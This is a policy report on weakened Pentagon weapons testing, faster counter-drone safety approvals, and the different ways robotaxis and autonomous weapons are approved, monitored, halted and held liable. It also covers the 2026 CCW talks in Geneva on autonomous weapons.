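The Pentagon's Operational Test and Evaluation office oversees realistic trials of major weapons. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains that Congress created it in 1983 to advise the defence secretary. The office is independent of the teams that develop and buy the weapons, who have an interest in good results.

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support, although it could ask for some back after 60 days. According to the order, an internal review had found that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed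 the delivery of the best weapons to troops. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts staff or authorised positions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. In August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which members of the congressional armed services committees wrote that authorised civilian positions had fallen from 126 to 30. They took these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

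GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's positions by department. They total 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the positions it lost. The number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the letter, staff also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO warned of "undocumented shortfalls" in new weapons.

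The members of Congress object that the department never produced an analysis to justify the cuts. They also want it to restore the office's unclassified annual reports, which had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Congress had given the office 60 days from the enactment of a 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation affected testing. The office missed that deadline and had still not submitted the report in May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

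GAO's findings are good evidence that there is now less oversight. They do not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger test office would have caught, but such a fault might take years to appear. A large test office also does not guarantee repairs, as the Army showed when it failed to fix the Patriot's known identification problems before 2003.

Speed and testing are sometimes compatible. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in short, repeated rounds and use digital twins, computer models that are updated to match a real system. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the members of Congress.

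The office gives the least oversight to weapons bought through the fastest routes. By February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 projects on a route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. The letter cites GAO's concern that the armed services may be using such routes to avoid realistic tests.

### Reusing safety reviews for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth has also tried to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under his memorandum of 28 September 2026, the armed services must not repeat a weapon's safety review if the system, its configuration and its use case are the same, unless "a material change creates a new risk". The quotation is from the department's announcement, as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer.

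ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, beyond safety reviews, the memorandum requires officials to use relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government. They must also grant interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing. According to the announcement, the memorandum does not change the rules for using these weapons or permit compromises to public safety.

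The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, argues that delay is dangerous. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US bases, and the department cites an inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed. A spokesman for its counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that the task force would not accept slow bureaucracy when the threat is moving fast. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for the reviews.

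Services can make stronger claims about a system's reliability by sharing test results. If three services each test the same system 100 times without a failure, each can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%, but together they can claim that it is below 1%. This works only if the trials are of the same system in similar conditions. It is difficult to decide what counts as a "material change", because a new version of the recognition software may create a new risk even though the radar and launcher are identical.

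Moving an unchanged system can also expose it to conditions it wasn't tested in. A counter-drone weapon that worked at a remote base could raise many more false alarms beside a city, because birds, balloons and delivery drones add clutter. A cautious reviewer would treat the new surroundings as a different use case or a material change, which the wording allows. But reviewers who have to justify a refusal, and whose delays the department records as a risk, have a reason to read the wording narrowly.

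Mistaken identity is a danger with these weapons. Funk and Toropin (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* that the US military used a laser in February 2026 to bring down a drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Aviation authorities then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, Texas. A safety review that covers only whether the laser works and whether its beam endangers the crew would not prevent that error. Reviewers would also need evidence on how well the system and its operators tell friendly drones from hostile ones where they will use it.

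Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes changes to which lawyers handle the reviews, but none to when the services may skip one. Federal agencies have also agreed to counter drones without compromising civilian safety, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. Since April, the Department of War Office of Inspector General has been examining how the services test, buy and use these systems, in its *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026).

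## Who must approve, monitor and stop these systems

The people who test and review American weapons work for the department that buys and uses them, while robotaxi companies answer to outside agencies and courts. Outside overseers can require permission before use, make operators report failures, halt a dangerous machine, and decide who pays or goes to prison for the harm it does.

| | US road vehicles | UK road vehicles, under the 2024 Act | US weapons |
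|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | Maker certifies the vehicle; some states require a permit | Government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | Senior Pentagon officials, for some autonomous weapons |
| Reporting of failures | Crashes, to the federal regulator | Safety information, to the government | Approvals and waivers, to Congress; no count of wrong targets |
| Power to halt use | Safety recall, or suspension of a state permit | Suspension or withdrawal of the authorisation | Commanders and the defence secretary |
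| Responsibility for harm | Courts divide it among drivers, companies and insurers | Insurer pays first and can then claim from the maker | Mostly the state; courts rarely hear claims from combat |

### Permission to drive

The US government does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the federal regulator, checks afterwards. States differ on whether anybody outside the company must examine a robotaxi service before it carries passengers. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, and its utilities commission also licenses passenger services. Texas required no permit for years and barred cities from making their own rules, so Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away during school journeys. A 2025 law has since introduced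 state authorisation for driverless commercial services there.

Companies can exploit differences between states' rules. In December 2016, Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit. California revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required much less. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on British roads only after the government is satisfied that it can do so safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The Act aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the human average in crash statistics. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator.

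Most of this system is not yet running. The government plans for it to take full effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026. A pilot that resembles a taxi service needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, a power that San Francisco and Austin lack.

Approval in advance works better against careless operators than against mistakes introduced later. A software release in August 2025 caused Waymo's cars to start driving past school buses. A regulator that had approved the cars in July would have seen none of those violations. To catch the fault, it would have had to examine each update and run its own school-bus tests. A company that updates its software every few weeks might then have to wait months to install a repair.

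### Permission to field a weapon

For weapons, the closest US counterpart to a permit is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not require a person to control the weapon or approve each shot. People can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, provided they take account of the laws of war and the weapon's known limits.

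Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in two steps:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon.
2. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

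The directive also requires tests to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. If the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. These demands are sensible, but the Pentagon's operational test office, which advises on the reviews, lost much of its staff in 2025.

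Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons usually do not need it, which gives developers a reason to describe a weapon's targets as a "specific target group" that an operator selected. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they do not target people. This covers systems such as the Phalanx gun, and probably a Patriot battery guarding a base. These weapons are exempt because they have a narrow task and a person watching, but Patriot batteries had both in 2003 and still shot down friendly jets.

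The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has no vote on a waiver, though a recent defence law requires the department to notify it of any. Because the directive is departmental policy, a defence secretary can also rewrite it without a vote, but the department must tell Congress within 30 days of a change. The January 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026, with no public sign of a newer one.

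### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The directive slows the adoption of some autonomous weapons, but a planned headquarters is meant to speed it up. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November from Project Agincourt, the team planning the command. The Pentagon intends to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January. The command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

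A new command of this kind must be authorised by law, but the memorandum says that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to develop and buy equipment normally held by the Army, Navy and other services. The command could then have both an interest in buying a weapon quickly and a large say in whether it is ready.

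The team's leaders present this as a stricter test than paperwork. In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, they wrote that the department would expand or cut systems based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat is realistic, but it seldom produces the records needed to work out how often software picks the wrong target. The letter gives no date for operational testing to start.

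Commanders in different regions will also be able to choose their own mix of systems. That is reasonable, since the Pacific and Europe pose different problems, but evidence from open water is of little use in judging how a system would perform in a European town. Nothing published so far indicates that the command would be exempt from Directive 3000.09.

### Reporting failures

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automated driving or driver-assistance software was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. The reports made much of the research on robotaxi safety possible.

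The reporting duty covers only crashes, so NHTSA has had to request data on other dangerous errors case by case. It also depends on companies reporting honestly and on time. In its reports on the San Francisco accident of October 2023, Cruise left out that its robotaxi had dragged the woman. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

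A California law that took effect in July 2026 partly fills the gap by letting police issue a notice to the company when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Previously, officers had no driver to ticket. But an officer must still be there to issue a notice. The British Act relies more on the companies, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured.

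The Pentagon must report to Congress each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports can reveal which weapons exist, but not how often they select the wrong target. The British findings on the Tornado and the US Navy's findings on the *Gettysburg* became public because officials chose to release them. Both accidents killed or endangered the armed forces' own crews. When the victims are on the other side, investigators have much less access and governments have less incentive.

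### Power to halt use

A manufacturer that determines a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicle for free. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall, which the company can fight in court. To win, the agency needs evidence of a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's cameras perform in poor visibility in October 2024. Two years later, the cars were still on the road and the investigation had not led to a recall.

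A state that issues permits can act much faster. California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways one day after the last incident there, without first having to identify the fault in the software. The order puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the data, but it applies only in California.

Powers to act quickly can also cause harm. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a ban that moves passengers into ordinary cars may cause some injuries. The freeway ban is easier to defend than a ban on the whole service, because the strong evidence for Waymo's safety comes from surface streets.

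Directive 3000.09 requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed weapon system that behaves in unintended ways. Commanders decide whether to do so. Congress can withhold money or pass a law, but no outside agency can suspend the use of a faulty weapon within a day.

### Responsibility for harm

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Its safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had also criticised Uber, but only the driver was punished. Civil courts can divide responsibility between a company and a driver. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death involving its Autopilot software, and the driver two-thirds. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million and has contested the verdict.

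British law settles more of this in advance. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victims and can then claim from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove what went wrong in the software. Under the 2024 Act, a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove itself. Instead, the authorised company may be fined or lose its authorisation.

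Victims of weapons rarely have such a route. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner shot down by the *Vincennes* in 1988 sued the US government and companies that built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because US law bars such claims over its forces' wartime activities. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without accepting liability.

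Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, regardless of how much they rely on software. Individual guilt is harder to establish because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. A commander who honestly expected a weapon to attack tanks did not intend to attack a bus, and the programmer may know nothing about the place where the attack happened. Panama's delegate at the Geneva talks argued that one purpose of human control is to settle who is legally responsible.

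Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes a sentence in the draft text that says responsibility cannot pass to machines. The sentence rules out blaming a machine, but it does not identify the person who should answer for a particular strike.

### What the expert group agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

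In September 2026 an expert group of these states adopted a non-binding set of "elements" for a possible instrument. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (an automatic transcript), the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, says the elements contain a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that the laws of war apply to them, a requirement for "control and human judgment" with measures to implement it, precautions from early in a weapon's life to its use, and provisions on responsibility.

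Negotiators bargained hard over the word order in "control and human judgment", which was "human judgment and control" in earlier drafts. Israel objected that some people would read the earlier wording as requiring a person to control the weapon throughout its operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through the system's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Singapore objected to a similar proposal, citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person cannot meaningfully intervene. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate.

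The ICRC accepted part of this argument. Its delegate said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack. A ship's crew could meet that standard by limiting when, where and at what its gun may fire, without approving every shot. The draft under discussion listed such limits on area and time but gave no figures. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met together. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional, and the ICRC insisted that all the measures must apply.

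On the last day, the chair recorded how the group understood its definition. According to the United Nations transcript, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without intervention, whatever use its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of objects and it selects among them, it is autonomous. If the Ukrainian account is accurate, the drone in Zaporizhzhia would qualify. A swarm searching for the scattered tanks of a formation would still be a borderline case.

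The final text is weaker than the draft in several places. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed a paragraph because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have diluted existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of the provisions on manufacturing. Human Rights Watch notes that references to design, development and ethics were also removed, as were the requirements for explainability and traceability. The chair said people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This does not replace a requirement for reliability, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable.

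### Why many states want binding rules

At the review conference that ended on 21 November, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. The ICRC regretted the outcome of the conference, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

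The ICRC wants limits on autonomous weapons and two outright bans. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, because that user cannot tell whether an attack will be lawful. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might get them too.

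For the rest, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and is protected again after they get off, but a tank remains a military objective. Under this restriction, the software would not have to judge whether a civilian object is being used for military purposes, which is one of the judgements it cannot make from appearance alone. An earlier draft included the restriction, but the ICRC failed to get it restored in the July 2026 draft. An army might refuse it partly because it would rule out some lawful attacks.

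In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urge states to act before armies use these systems routinely. Austria fears that states will each adopt their own interpretations. It told the preparatory meeting in September that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

### Why other states resist them

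Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full and that there is no convincing case for further restrictions. Its delegate said states should choose their own forms of human control and that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Washington has long held that existing law is sufficient and that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. Israel also opposed the binding mandate.

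Existing law covers these weapons, but there are no prohibitions or restrictions specific to them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The disagreement is over whether general rules are enough. A ban on indiscriminate attacks does not specify whether a drone may search for ten minutes or two hours, or whether a 5% chance of attacking the wrong truck is acceptable. National rules could set these limits and could change faster than a treaty when the technology does, but a government at war can also loosen its own rules faster. The claim that autonomous weapons will spare civilians is plausible for some tasks, but no army has published the error rates needed to test it.

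Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and would not become the basis for a treaty. It also insisted that states need not share source code or training data. That would make a treaty hard to verify, because inspectors who cannot see the code would struggle to tell whether an update had let a drone choose its own targets.

Supporters could avoid a veto by negotiating outside the CCW. Campaigners against landmines did so after disappointing CCW talks, and obtained a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but it still led many other countries to destroy their stocks. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the ban because of the threat from Russia, so even states that accept a ban may abandon it when they feel endangered.

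### Which duties fit the documented failures

The most useful new rule for robotaxis would require companies to report dangerous errors that don't end in a crash, along with how often the cars met the same situation. A regulator with weekly figures might have noticed the school-bus problem before Waymo's engineers did, and could certainly have checked whether the fix worked. Permits could also require companies to prove that they have enough staff to handle a mass stoppage like the one during San Francisco's power cut. California's new law lets emergency officials order a fleet to avoid an area, but that does not move cars that are already stuck.

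Uber's car shows why designs should be reviewed in advance. A competent reviewer would have questioned a one-second pause before emergency braking and software that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. California's regulators would probably have missed both problems when issuing a testing permit, because the process did not involve examining the software closely.

Only some of the ICRC's proposals would have prohibited the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have applied, because the drone was reportedly looking for propane tanks. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature would have prohibited the attack, since a petrol station isn't one. But existing law already protects a petrol station that serves no military purpose, and Russia rejects new rules. The ban on targeting people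 would have covered the drones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, which may help explain why states at war are reluctant to accept it.

Neither proposal would have prevented the friendly-fire accidents. The Patriot batteries and the *Gettysburg* were defending against missiles, which are military objectives by nature, and people either made the decision to fire or could have stopped it. Better training and prompt repairs would have addressed the causes more directly, as would rules that crews must be told when their identification equipment is unreliable and must then confirm an unknown aircraft's identity by radio before firing.
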